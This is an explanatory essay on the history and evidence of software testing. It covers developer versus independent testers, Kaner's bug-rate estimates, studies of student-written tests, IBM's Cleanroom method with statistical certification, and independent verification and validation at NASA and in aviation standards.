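Some companies had separate testers before Myers published his rule. SitePoint's *Software testing a history* describes its writer joining the test department of the computer company Datapoint in 1974. It says that in earlier days programmers did most of the testing of their own code, aiming to get the application working without crashing the system. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that every development organisation needs an independent group to test its products.

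David Gelperin and Bill Hetzel divided this history into periods in their 1988 article *The Growth of Software Testing*. Until 1956, people hardly distinguished testing from debugging. From 1957 to 1978, the main aim of testing was to demonstrate that a program met its requirements. They dated the next period, in which testers set out to find faults, from Myers's book. From 1983 the emphasis moved to evaluating a product throughout its development, and from 1988 to preventing faults. These periods follow what leading writers and standards recommended, so they are only a rough guide to what ordinary companies did. They do suggest that testing became a separate job because a program's author, who was an obvious person to demonstrate that it worked, was a less obvious choice to look for its faults.

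Microsoft set up separate test groups in the mid-1980s, after customers had found serious bugs in its early products, according to Michael Cusumano and Richard Selby's 1995 book *Microsoft Secrets*. By the 1990s it had about as many testers as developers and often paired them. A developer could give a tester a private copy of new code before adding it to the shared version. Testers recorded each failure in a database, developers corrected the code, and testers checked the correction before closing the report.

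Cusumano and Selby report that the first test groups made some developers careless, because they expected the testers to catch their mistakes. In 1987 Microsoft released a version of Word for the Macintosh with hundreds of bugs, some of which destroyed users' work. A separate tester can add less than expected if the author tests less in response. Suppose an author working alone would find 80 of 100 faults, and a tester would find half of whatever remains. Together they leave 10 faults. If the author relaxes and finds only 60, they leave 20, as many as the author would have left alone.

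### How many of their own bugs programmers find

Cem Kaner, who had worked as both a programmer and a tester, attacked the belief that programmers can't find their own bugs. Kaner (2003), in *How Many Lightbulbs Does It Take To Change A Tester?*, distinguishes a programmer's private bug rate, which counts every bug they make, from the public rate, which counts only those left when they hand the code to someone else. Published estimates of the private rate ranged from 15 to 150 bugs per 100 statements. Public rates of one to three per 100 were not unusual. The share that programmers find themselves is then

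share found = 1 − (public rate / private rate)

This gives a range from 80% (1 − 3/15) to 99.3% (1 − 1/150). A year later, *Software Testing as a Social Science* (Kaner, 2004) gave a range of 96.7% to 99.7%, based on 150 bugs per 100 lines, of which 0.5 to 5 remained in the delivered program.

These percentages are rough because Kaner combined estimates of bugs made with separate estimates of bugs left, rather than following the same programs from first draft to handover. His own check was an informal, unpublished study in which about ten programmers at Telenova recorded their bugs for two weeks in 1986. He also credited programmers with the bugs that their compilers and other tools caught. A rate of 150 bugs per 100 lines must include many typing slips that the computer rejects at once.

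Programmers can find nearly all their own bugs and still be bad at finding the kind Myers worried about. Suppose the parcel programmer makes 97 typing slips and misreads the specification in three places. If they correct every slip but none of the misreadings, they have found 97% of their bugs and none of the ones that needed a second reader. Kaner similarly concluded that testers should look for the bugs in programmers' "blind spots", and that repeating the kinds of tests the programmers had already run would not turn up many more. At one to three remaining bugs per 100 statements, a program of 50,000 statements still reaches its testers with 500 to 1,500 bugs.

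### What separation costs

Kaner also questioned the custom of keeping testers away from the code. He saw one advantage in it, because testers who can't learn about a product from its code have to gather information that the programmer probably never considered. The carrier's tester, for example, might ask the clerks what they charge for a 20 kg parcel. But testers who can read the code can better judge which tests are worth running and can help the programmers track down a fault.

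A small study in the Netherlands illustrates both sides. In *How do students test software units?* (2021), Bijlsma, Doorn and colleagues asked 31 first-year students who had never studied testing to write test cases for four short functions. One function was supposed to return the length of the longest run of days below zero. Its counter started at −1 instead of 0, so it undercounted by one day any run that began on the first day. Most sets of test cases that the researchers could classify used only ordinary input. In four answers across the exercises, however, students spotted a bug by reading the code and wrote a test to expose it. One chose the temperatures −1, −1, 0 and 1, for which the function returns 1 day instead of 2.

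For one exercise, the students got a description but no code. Many tried to imagine the code and based their tests on that. Hiding a program from testers therefore doesn't ensure that they approach the problem differently from its author, because they may imagine much the same program.

Using a separate test team also delays feedback. Programmers who run their own tests see the result almost immediately. With a separate team, as Kaner describes it, they deliver a version of the program and wait for a report. By the time it arrives, they may have moved on to other work and written more code that depends on the faulty code.

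Kaner also objected to letting test groups block a release. He thought this took responsibility away from the project manager, who decides how to balance quality against cost and time. Managers could approve a weak product, expecting the testers to reject it and take the blame for the delay. The same problem occurs when developers test less because someone else will check.

### Testing returns to the developers

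During the 2010s several large companies merged their test teams back into development. Microsoft had already moved towards testers who could program, called software development engineers in test. In 2014 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Bloomberg that for cloud software it often made sense to have developers test and fix bugs instead of a separate team of testers. That year the company cut many testing jobs and gave many of the remaining testers and developers a single engineering role.

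The main reason was speed. When Microsoft sold a program in a box every two or three years, it could spend months testing each release. A company that changes an online service every week can't wait several days for another team's report. Developers could also automate more of their tests. With an online service, they had a new way to find faults: they could release a change to a small share of users, watch for trouble and withdraw it quickly if necessary.

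That last method, watching a live service, works well for failures that anyone can recognise but does little for misreadings of the specification. If the carrier gave its new parcel program to 1% of its customers, a crash would show up within minutes, but a wrong price of 9 euros at 20 kg would not, because the program would appear to work normally and most customers would pay.

Yahoo also removed its separate test team, and in 2015 its executives told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that errors had fallen and releases had become faster. This suggests that developers can take over the work without disaster, but it is weak evidence that the testers had been useless. Companies that made this change usually changed their tools and release schedules too, so the results can't be attributed only to removing the test team.

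Merged teams still have people other than the author look at the code. Groce says that modern practices such as code reviews and pull requests, in which a programmer submits a change for colleagues to inspect, encourage Weinberg's egoless programming. A team that combines author testing with such reviews still applies much of Weinberg's remedy, even though it no longer follows Myers's rule.

### Comparing authors with other testers

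There is very little direct evidence on whether other people test a program better than its author does. A fair experiment would give the author and an outsider the same unfinished program and the same time to test it, then compare the faults they found. Comparing their tests on a finished program would favour the outsider, because authors normally fix the faults their own tests find before they hand the program in.

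The nearest evidence comes from programming courses in which teachers run every student's tests on every other student's program. Michael Goldwasser proposed this in 2002, but it remained rare. Edwards, Shams and colleagues (2012), in *Running students' software tests against each others' code*, explain that students now usually write their tests as program code. These tests may refer to details of the student's own solution, so they may not run with anyone else's. They built a tool that rewrites the tests to fix this problem, and used it for 240,158 test runs on 147 programs.

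In that study, most students' programs passed at least 90% of the class's tests, but only five of the 101 students had programs that passed them all. Unless the failing tests were wrong, nearly every student had apparently missed something in their own program. However, this compares one student with a whole class, so it doesn't show how much one more person would find, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to hire a tester.

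Bijlsma and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Edwards and Shams that comes closer to answering that. Students' tests covered 95.4% of branches on average but detected only 13.6% of the bugs in the class's programs. A classmate would therefore have found perhaps one in seven of the bugs that a student had left in their own program. About 90% of the tests were much alike, so a second student would mostly have repeated the first one's tests. The grading also rewarded coverage, which gave students little reason to hunt for bugs.

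*Comparing test quality measures for assessing student-written tests* (Edwards and Shams, 2014) found no strong correlation between the coverage of students' tests and their ability to reveal bugs. *Automated Assessment of Student-written Tests Based on Defect-detection Capability* (Shams, 2015), a dissertation that used more than 36,500 actual human errors, also found no strong correlation. In both studies, the best predictor of how well a student's tests would find bugs was how well those tests did on classmates' programs.

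Stronger testers find bugs in more programs than the average classmate does. In a course whose results appear in University of Washington's *ps3 crosscheck*, the teachers discarded tests that failed on correct solutions, then ran the rest on every student's program. The staff's tests found bugs in 59% of the programs. Four of the top-ranked students each found bugs in 44% to 50% of their classmates' programs, and no classmate's correct tests found any in theirs. One capable outsider could find a bug in about half of the programs that students had considered ready to hand in. The students had no extra time to check their own programs again, however, and might have found some of these bugs themselves if they had.

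Students in Goldwasser's course who wrote correct programs also tended to write better tests. Their tests exposed 87% of the flawed programs, while those of students with incorrect programs exposed 63%, according to Buffardi and Valdivia (2019) in *The Significance of Positive Verification in Unit Test Assessment*. A misunderstanding that affected both a student's code and tests could explain this pattern, as could ordinary differences in ability.

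To separate the two explanations, Buffardi and Valdivia compared each student with themselves. They asked 39 students to write four functions for a game of noughts and crosses, and tests for them. Each student had to hide a bug in one assigned function and try to get the other three right. The researchers then ran each student's tests for a function on every student's version of it.

Most students tested some functions well and others badly. When their tests reliably distinguished correct versions of a function from faulty ones, their own version passed 87% of the instructor's tests on average. The average was 72% when their tests accepted nearly every version and 70% when they rejected nearly every version. Better tests went with better code even among functions by the same student, so differences in ability between students can't be the whole explanation.

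Nearly half of the students (47%) wrote tests that rejected most of the correct versions of at least one function. Misreading the description would have this effect, but so would a slip in writing the test. Some functions may also have been harder than others, which would make both the code and the tests worse even if the student had read the description correctly.

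## Cleanroom: developers who never run their code

Glenford Myers wanted somebody else to test a program, but its author could still run it while writing it. At the start of the 1980s, Harlan Mills and his colleagues at IBM's Federal Systems Division developed a method that didn't let developers run their own code. They called it Cleanroom, after the rooms in which chip makers keep out contamination, because it aims to keep faults out of a program rather than remove them later. The developers write the code and argue with one another about whether it is correct. A separate certification team is the first to run it.

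### Reviewing instead of running

A Cleanroom project starts with a precise specification, preferably in formal notation. *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* (Linger, 1993) describes three views of each part of a program. The black box states what the part must do after any history of inputs. The state box replaces that history with stored data, and the clear box gives the procedure. The parcel program hardly needs the state box, since each price depends on only one weight. But if every tenth parcel travelled free, the price would also depend on earlier parcels, and the state box would need a counter.

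The developers build the system in increments, each of which adds something users could try. Mills, Dyer and Linger report in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (1987) that increments on IBM's early projects typically had 5,000 to 15,000 lines. The certification team tests each increment together with the earlier ones.

Before handing over an increment, the developers go through its code as a group and check every control structure against the specification. For the comparison in the parcel program, they would ask whether 5 euros is always right when the weight is less than 20, and whether 9 euros is always right when it isn't. The second check fails because 9 euros is wrong for a parcel that weighs exactly 20 kg. The Software Technology Support Center's *Cleanroom Pamphlet* (1995), a US Air Force publication, explains that a program can have a virtually infinite number of paths but needs only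 a finite number of such checks.

This review can catch the fault whether the programmer mistyped the comparison or never thought about 20 kg. It can also catch a programmer's misreading of the carrier's sentence, but only if whoever wrote the formal specification read that sentence correctly.

### Why IBM banned private debugging

Developers could at most check that their code compiled. When the IBM engineer Allen Currit presented the method at a NASA workshop, he said it kept programmers away from the computer as much as possible, according to the *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Software Engineering Workshop* (1983).

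One reason for the ban was developers' habit of choosing convenient tests. Dyer and Mills (1981), in *Cleanroom Software Development*, argued that developers who pick their own early tests know which parts of the system must work to pass them. They can then neglect or omit the other parts without the tests revealing it. If outsiders draw the tests at random, the developers have to be ready for anything a user might do.

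Another reason was that debugging can introduce new errors. A programmer who sees a failure tends to change whatever will make it go away, which may break something elsewhere. Linger calls debugging the most error-prone process in software development and says it produces programs that are "right in the small, wrong in the large".

The ban also made the quality figures complete, because in Cleanroom every failure is recorded from the first run onwards. In an ordinary project, nobody knows how many faults the programmers fixed in private, which is why Kaner had to piece together his estimates from separate sources. Mills and colleagues thought that programmers would write simpler code if they had to convince their teammates that it was correct. They wrote that the team should revise any program that looks hard to verify.

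They also had some evidence that the faults left after reviewing were less harmful than those left after debugging. In one early project, developers verified about half of the product and debugged the rest. The verified half accounted for a quarter of the faults and less than a tenth of the severe failures, and its faults took about a fifth as long to correct. This comparison can't rule out that the debugged half was harder to write.

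### Testing by simulating the users

The certification team doesn't choose tests to find as many faults as possible. It tries to measure how often the program will fail in use, which takes four steps:

1. The team lists what users can do with the program and estimates how often they will do each thing. This is the usage model.
2. It draws test cases at random according to those frequencies.
3. It runs them, compares the results with the specification, and records how long the program ran, or how many uses it handled, before each failure.
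4. It uses these figures to estimate reliability, usually as the mean time to failure.

The developers don't see these tests in advance, so they are held-out tests.

Mills and colleagues justified this approach with data that Edward Adams had collected on IBM's own products. Some faults caused a failure every 18 months, while others would take more than 5,000 years to cause one. More than half would cause a failure less than once in 1,500 years. A company could remove over 60% of the faults and reduce the failure rate by less than 3%. The number of faults is therefore a poor guide to what users will experience, and a tester who hunts for obscure ones may hardly help them. Random tests that imitate users tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first.

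### How many tests are enough

Suppose a program fails on a share p of uses. The chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is no more than α, and the program does pass them all, the team can reject a failure rate of p or higher at level α:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ log α / log(1 − p)

Excluding a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence (p = 0.001, α = 0.05) takes 2,995 tests without a failure, the figure that Poore, Mills and Mutchler (1993) give in *Planning and Certifying Software*. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number only to 4,603, but excluding a much lower failure rate takes far more tests. For small p and 95% confidence, n is about 3/p, so excluding a rate of one failure in a million takes about three million tests.

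The 95% describes the test procedure, under which a program that fails at least once in 1,000 uses has at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that a program that has passed is good enough. The procedure also rejects many good programs. Poore and colleagues give the example of a program that fails once in 500 uses when the requirement allows one failure in 100. At 90% confidence, it must pass 230 tests in a row, and it has more than a one-in-three chance of failing to do so. If the team instead runs 531 tests and allows two failures, the chance of wrongly rejecting the program drops below 10%. If the developers fix a fault that the tests reveal, they have to restart the count, because the earlier tests were of a different program.

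This assumes the usage model is right. Suppose one customer in 500 sends a parcel of exactly 20 kg, because people fill their boxes up to the limit. The faulty program then fails once in 500 uses, twice the permitted rate. If the testers know this and draw weights accordingly, 2,995 tests will almost certainly include a 20 kg parcel. If they instead treat all 40,000 possible weights as equally likely, there is a 93% chance that they will never try one and will therefore certify the program.

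The calculation also depends on a correct oracle. If the oracle detects only a share d of failures, each test exposes a failure with probability dp, and the condition becomes (1 − dp)ⁿ ≤ α. An oracle that misses half the failures doubles the number of tests needed. If the certification team has misread the price list in the same way as the developers, d is zero for this fault and no number of tests will expose it.

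### A model of improvement

Nearly 3,000 tests without a failure is a lot to ask of a program that is still changing. Each fix creates a new version, which the team may test only briefly before the next fix replaces it. Currit, Dyer and Mills (1986), in *Certifying the reliability of software*, proposed a statistical model for projecting reliability at release. Mills and colleagues write it as

MTTF = M × Rᶜ

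where M is the mean time to failure at the start, c is the number of changes made so far, and R is the factor by which each change improves matters. A program that starts with 10 uses between failures, and improves by half with each fix, reaches about 577 after ten fixes. If the fixes do more harm than good, R is below 1.

Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

log MTTF = log M + c × log R

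The team can then fit a line to the logarithms of the observed times between failures and extend it to the version about to be released. Poore and colleagues add a correction, because converting the fitted logarithms back into times would otherwise bias the estimate.

R would be constant if, for example, each fault in a long series caused failures half as often as the one before, and testers found them in that order. Each fix would then double the mean time to failure. If a program instead had ten faults that each caused failures equally often, the first fix would increase the mean time to failure by only 11% and the ninth by 100%. Adams's data make equal faults implausible, but they don't show that R is constant. Mills and colleagues acknowledged that there was no way to know that the model's parameters were exactly right, so they said that developer and customer should treat the model as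 a contractual basis for certification.

Poore and colleagues show how much reliability estimates depend on the model in practice. They certified a system of about 24,000 lines of Ada, half of them reused from a library, in four increments. Their 989 tests produced 36 failures, including seven related to the reused code and three caused by the compiler. The model's final estimate was one failure in about 473 uses. Yet the last version had run only about 100 tests without failing, which the team entered as 200 because stopping before a failure understates the time to the next one. By the sampling formula, 100 passes rule out only failure rates of about 3% or more at the 95% level, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 473 would take about 1,400 passes. A best estimate is expected to be more optimistic than a 95% limit, but much of the gap comes from assuming that earlier improvements would continue.

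### Fifteen student teams

*Cleanroom Software Development* (Selby, Basili and Baker, 1985) reports the main experiment on Cleanroom, held at the University of Maryland. Fifteen teams, nominally of three students each, wrote the same electronic mail system in six weeks. The students averaged 1.6 years of professional experience, and the finished systems ranged from about 800 to 2,300 lines. Ten teams used Cleanroom in 1982, while five teams in the following year's course could run and debug their programs.

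Both groups also delivered their systems in stages to an independent tester, who ran random tests and reported the results. The experiment therefore tested the ban on running one's own code and gives little evidence about the value of independent testing. To build the usage model, the researchers asked eleven experienced users of the university's mail system how often they used each function. The researchers scored every team on 16 required functions and ran 50 random user sessions on each final version.

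Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, if the method had no effect. The last column excludes a control "team" of one very experienced person.

| | Cleanroom | Control | p, all teams | p, without the one-person team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions completed | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 | 0.197 |
| Sessions passed, ignoring repeated failures | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 | 0.128 |
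| Sessions passed, counting repeated failures | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 | 0.285 |
| Deliveries made | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Hours connected to the computer | 41.0 | 71.3 | 0.089 | 0.012 |

The Cleanroom teams did better in every comparison, but the evidence that their programs were better is weak, especially when the one-person team is excluded. Selby and colleagues emphasised the results that ignored repeat failures from the same fault. The results that count repeats are closer to what users would experience, because users are affected each time a fault causes a failure. In those results, the difference between the teams could more easily be due to chance.

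The result for deliveries is much firmer. All ten Cleanroom teams made every planned delivery, compared with two of the five control teams. Perhaps teams that couldn't debug had less reason to hold a version back, although their work doesn't seem to have been less complete. Selby and colleagues suggest that the control teams concentrated on what a tester would look at and sometimes left out whole classes of functions. Those teams reported spending 52% of their checking time on functional testing and 39% on review.

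Twenty-four of the 28 Cleanroom students who answered the survey missed running their programs at least somewhat. Eleven said the ban hadn't affected their style at all. When asked whether they would use the method again as programmers, 22 of 27 said yes, though most of those wouldn't use it all the time, and the other five said only if they had to. Selby and colleagues noted that some students may have answered to please the instructor.

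The design has other weaknesses. The groups took the course in different years, and Selby was both a researcher and the independent tester, so he would have known which teams had used Cleanroom. The scoring of completed functions was partly subjective. Oruganti (1992), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Cleanroom Software Development Method*, points out that the Maryland teams used neither formal specifications nor rigorous arguments for correctness. They reviewed their code without running it, but that was only part of what Mills intended.

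### What companies reported

Industrial projects came closer to the full method. Linger listed projects at IBM, NASA and elsewhere that together produced more than half a million lines of code. From the first run to the end of testing, the certification teams found between 0 and 5.1 faults per thousand lines, with an average of 3.3. By Linger's figures, traditional software has 30 to 50 faults per thousand lines when it enters unit testing. One of the projects, an IBM product that restructured COBOL programs, had 52,000 lines of new code, which needed 179 corrections during testing. An aerospace company then used the product intensively for six months without finding an error in the restructured programs.

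Reported productivity rose as well. Linger says that the first Cleanroom project at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center produced 780 lines per person-month, 80% above the previous average there. An early analysis of that work, *The cleanroom case study in the Software Engineering Laboratory*, found evidence of lower failure rates but said only that the method may increase productivity. In an overview by Linger in the Software Technology Support Center's pamphlet, the telecommunications company Ericsson reports a 70% gain in development productivity on a 374,000-line operating system.

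These results are hard to dismiss, because programs that nobody has ever run normally contain far more faults. But many of them were made public by Linger, who helped develop the method and worked at the IBM centre that trained other teams in it. The fault counts also depend on the kind of testing. Random usage tests are designed to find faults that cause frequent failures, so they may miss rarer ones that a traditional team's tests would have found.

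### Objections and replies

The testing specialist Boris Beizer wrote the best-known attack on Cleanroom, *Cleanroom process model* (1997). He called the method's favourable publicity unwarranted, complained that almost nobody had published any criticism, and observed that the method had stayed out of the mainstream for more than 20 years. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Counterclaims*, lists his main questions: whether the comparisons with other methods were fair, why anyone should give up unit testing, and why Cleanroom's supporters trusted reliability models so much when good usage models are hard to get.

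Linger tried to make the comparison fair by counting faults from the first run for both kinds of software. Traditional projects often start counting later and leave out faults that programmers found in private unit tests. His method corrects this bias, but it still compares different programs written by different people. The case for reading code is stronger than the case for Cleanroom as a whole. At the 1983 NASA workshop, Dave Card compared 22 similar systems and found that those whose developers had read more of the code were about 29% more reliable, after adjusting for factors such as the programmers' experience. Those developers could also run their programs, so his result supports adding reviews but not banning developers from running their code.

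Losing unit testing matters most for code that users rarely reach. If one session in 10,000 reaches a certain part of a program, 2,995 random sessions have only about a 26% chance of running it. Mills and colleagues replied that verification covers the structure of the whole program, including the rare parts. Oruganti adds that certification teams also run a limited number of chosen tests on rare but vital functions. Still, a reviewer can overlook a mistake in a rare part, and a customer may be the first to run it.

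Oruganti reports some encouraging evidence for usage models. Researchers at Miami University repeated the Maryland survey with ten other mail users, whose answers gave a usage model very close to the one from Maryland. But these people were describing a kind of program they already used, and a team building something new has no such users to ask.

Supporters also made the method easier to adopt. The Air Force pamphlet reprints a 1994 article in which Hausler, Linger and Trammell recommend introducing Cleanroom in phases, starting with its principles and adding the full formality later. Cleanroom still didn't become common. In *Cleanroom experience*, Sommerville (2008) found no recent reports of its use and noted that most of the successes had come from the method's developers. He thought it worked for skilled and committed engineers in technologically advanced organisations, and that nobody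 knew whether it would work elsewhere.

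## Independent verification and its three kinds of independence

Cleanroom gave testing to a separate team, but that team can still share the developers' manager and budget. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) tries to remove those ties also, by having people outside the development organisation verify and validate the product, usually while the developers are still working on it. According to *Software Verification and Validation* (Wallace and Fujii, 1989), the practice began after a programming error destroyed a Mariner spacecraft at launch in the early 1960s. The US Air Force then required an independent review of the guidance software for all its mission-critical space launches.

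The usual definition of independence comes from IEEE Standard 1012, which began as the 1986 standard for verification and validation plans. The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, as does NASA's software handbook. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

### What the independent team controls

Technical independence means the checkers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own test and analysis tools. If a separate version of a tool would cost too much, they may share the developers' tool, but they should test it first because a faulty tool can hide faults in the software.

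Suppose the carrier hires an outside company to test the parcel program, gives it a protected budget and lets it examine whatever it likes. The testers ask the programmer what "up to 20" means, and write down 9 euros as the correct price for 20 kg. They have managerial and financial independence but lack technical independence. Testers who read the price list themselves might misread it the same way, but they would have a chance of getting it right.

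Managerial independence puts IV&V in an organisation separate from both the developers and the project's managers. The IV&V team chooses which parts to examine, which methods to use, when to work and which problems to pursue. It sends its findings to the developers and the managers at the same time, without anyone's approval. The carrier's testers would lack managerial independence if the development manager told them to check only the layout of the invoices, even if they had read the price list correctly and had plenty of money.

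Financial independence means that an organisation outside development controls the IV&V budget. Otherwise, developers who are running late can spend the testing money on programming. Even if the carrier's testers read the price list correctly, choose to examine the pricing code and report directly to the carrier's directors, a development manager who controls their budget could cut it before they try 20 kg. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, quote R. O. Lewis, who asks in a textbook on IV&V whether a meat inspector should work for the packing house.

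### Five degrees of independence

An organisation can have each kind of independence in full, in part or hardly at all. IEEE describes five common arrangements and rates each kind of independence as rigorous, conditional or minimal:

| Form | Who checks the software | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
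| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works alongside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Other staff of the company that develops the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Staff of that company who work alongside the developers | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

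The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another verifying it. This example comes from *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* (National Academies Press, 1993), part of a review of Space Shuttle software by a committee of the US National Research Council.

In the modified form, a "prime integrator" manages the whole system and hires one company to write the software and another to check it. IEEE rates this form's financial independence as rigorous because the checkers have a separate budget. But the committee noted that both companies get their direction and funding from the same part of the prime integrator. The separate budget gives the checkers little protection if the manager who has to deliver the system can cut their funding.

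Checkers in the integrated form attend the developers' reviews and comment on unfinished work. This gives the developers faster feedback, but the checkers may adopt the developers' assumptions. Internal checkers already know the system. However, IEEE warns that they may share the assumption that hid an error from the developers, and that colleagues may pressure them to be lenient. Embedded checkers mainly make sure that the developers follow their own procedures.

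### More independence for more dangerous software

IEEE's four integrity levels reflect how much harm an error could do and how likely its triggering conditions are. An error that could kill someone puts the software at level 4, or level 3 if those conditions seldom arise. An error that causes some financial loss, such as the parcel fault, can put it anywhere from level 1 to level 3, depending on how often the conditions occur. In the 2004 edition, IEEE said that regulations and other standards generally require classical IV&V at level 4, and recommended the modified form for level 3. The 2025 edition still has four levels (IEEE, 2025).

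Aviation uses a similar scale. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets a list of objectives for each level of danger. Developers must meet some of these "with independence":

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
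| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

For verification, independence here means that someone other than an item's author checks it, or that a tool does an equivalent check. At levels A and B, for example, someone else has to check that the source code meets its detailed requirements, while at level C the author may do so. This requirement is narrower than that of classical IV&V, because the checker can be a colleague who reports to the same manager and doesn't need managerial or financial independence.

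### Who checked the Space Shuttle's software

The Shuttle programme combined the modified and internal forms. Contractors such as IBM wrote the software, and each had an internal IV&V team that reported to a different part of the company from the developers. Two other contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, also checked the software and reported to NASA. Intermetrics concentrated on the ascent and descent phases, and checked other software only when the programme identified a pressing issue. This limited its managerial independence, because an independent team should decide for itself what to check.

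The committee also described the safety office at Johnson Space Center, which had managerial but not financial independence. It reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme, but got part of its money from the programme. The Air Force and Navy sometimes went further than NASA and had their IV&V contractors report to a group completely outside the programme concerned.

The committee thought a project should have more IV&V when an undetected error would have serious consequences, especially if the software is changing a lot and deadlines are critical. But it observed that critical deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut IV&V. This was a general remark, and the committee gave no example from the Shuttle. If the committee is right, projects are most likely to lose independent checks when developers are rushed and more likely to make mistakes.

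### How NASA chooses and checks projects

NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a page of its software engineering handbook, lists three groups of projects that must have IV&V:

- projects that carry people into space, cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime or involve significant radioactive material
- projects that cost between $250 million and $1 billion, and cheaper ones with high priority, if their payloads are in NASA's two most critical risk classes
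- any other project that the head of a mission directorate selects.

NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance used to make the selections in the third group. Under the newer rule, the directorates responsible for the missions make them, and those directorates have more to lose from delays.

NASA's IV&V facility performs IV&V unless NASA approves another provider. When the facility can't afford to cover a project that qualifies, the project must pay for IV&V itself or obtain a waiver. The handbook says the developers must not control the IV&V budget, but a project that pays for its own checks may still put financial pressure on the checkers, as the Shuttle programme could with the safety office.

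The IV&V team should start no later than the system requirements review. It identifies the riskiest parts of the software and negotiates a plan with the project. The handbook also says that the team determines its own scope, methods and schedule, so its managerial independence partly depends on how much it concedes in the negotiations.

NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) tells the team to develop its own understanding of the system and check whether the software does what it should, avoids doing what it shouldn't, and responds as expected under adverse conditions. Testers who ran only positive tests would mostly check the first of these. The team tracks every issue it raises until someone resolves it, and colleagues review the most serious ones before the team reports them to the project. At major milestones, the team recommends whether the project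 should go ahead, but the project's managers decide.

### One experiment for and one against

The nearest thing to a controlled experiment is *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), which NASA's Langley Research Center funded. Two groups developed software from the same requirements, and only one had an IV&V team. Arthur and Nance report that this group found errors a full phase of development earlier, removed them in significantly less time and with half the effort, and produced a substantially more robust program. But with only one group of each kind, the study can't rule out that the IV&V group was simply better.

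An earlier comparison at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center gave much less encouraging results. In *Methodology Evaluation*, Page compared two satellite ground software projects that had an independent team with two similar past projects that didn't. The independent team came from a different part of the same contractor as the developers, and its work took 16% to 18% as much effort as development.

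The team did help with misunderstandings. Requirements errors, as a share of all errors recorded from the start of coding, fell by 84% to 90%, and the projects had very few late surprises about what the software should do. A second reading of the specification should help most with these errors. But complex design errors were no less common, and the finished software had more errors per thousand lines than average for its kind. The two projects also cost about 85% more than the earlier pair for the same amount of code.

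The 85% probably exaggerates the cost of IV&V. The developers on the two newer projects spent 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines, or about 2.6 with the independent team's work included. Goddard's average for such software was 1.7, so the projects cost roughly 50% more than average. The two earlier projects must therefore have been unusually cheap. Page also said that the teams had made many mistakes in their first attempt at IV&V. He expected it to become cost-effective for projects of 10 to 12 staff-years, somewhat larger than Goddard's average of eight, and for smaller projects if they produced flight software.

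### Evidence from larger projects

Wallace and Fujii compare the Goddard results with a 1981 study by J. W. Radatz of four larger projects, including missile-tracking and avionics software. The programs ranged from 90,000 to 176,000 lines, and the smallest was almost twice the size of the largest Goddard project. The IV&V teams in Radatz's study reported 1,259 discrepancies and detected 50% to 89% of errors before development testing began.

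Radatz estimated how much time programmers saved by not having to find these errors themselves, and subtracted the time they spent evaluating the reports. When IV&V started with the requirements, the savings came to between 92% and 180% of its cost. When it started at coding or later, they came to only 20% to 28%. On these figures, IV&V has to start early to pay for itself. The savings are hard to check because they depend on an estimate of how long the programmers would otherwise have taken to find the errors.

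Organisations rarely assign projects to IV&V at random, so it is hard to learn much by comparing projects that have it with those that don't. According to *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*, SpaceRef's summary of a report by NASA's Inspector General, the agency selects its riskiest software projects for IV&V each year. Suppose 20% of risky projects would fail without IV&V and it halves that rate, while 5% of ordinary projects fail without it. Someone comparing the two groups would see failure rates of 10% with IV&V and 5% without, and might conclude that IV&V doubles the risk. The bias can also favour IV&V, because a customer who pays for independent checks may also hire better developers and give them more time.

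### A claimed return of 83 to 1

A 2008 NASA study, which a NASA conference presentation quotes, found estimates of the financial return ranging from 1.5 to 12 and no common method for calculating them.

NASA's IV&V facility claimed a far higher return in its report for 2006. It said that $19 million of spending had produced a benefit of $1.6 billion, or 83 to 1. *Rocket science and big money*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the calculation. NASA assumed that a mistake in the requirements costs 200 times as much to fix once the software is in use as it does at the start, with smaller multiples for issues found at later stages. It multiplied the number of issues from each stage by the multiple for that stage, added up the results and divided by the total number of issues:

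186,505 / 2,239 ≈ 83

This figure is only the average of the assumed multiples, and doesn't include what IV&V spent to find each issue. Suppose an early fix costs $100 and a late one $8,300. Finding the mistake early saves $8,200 in repairs, which is a good return if IV&V spent $1,000 finding it but a loss if it spent $20,000. The ratio of the late cost to the early one is 83 in both cases.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have found these issues before the software went into use. The essay estimates that the ratio would have been less than 3 to 1 if the developers had found each issue a stage later.

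### Cost, delay and inside knowledge

Lewis estimated that IV&V adds 10% to 18% to the cost of development, with lower percentages for larger projects. Arthur and Nance argue that this is small compared with a product's lifetime cost. If maintenance accounts for 60% of that cost, even 18% of the development cost is 7.2% of the total (0.18 × 0.40).

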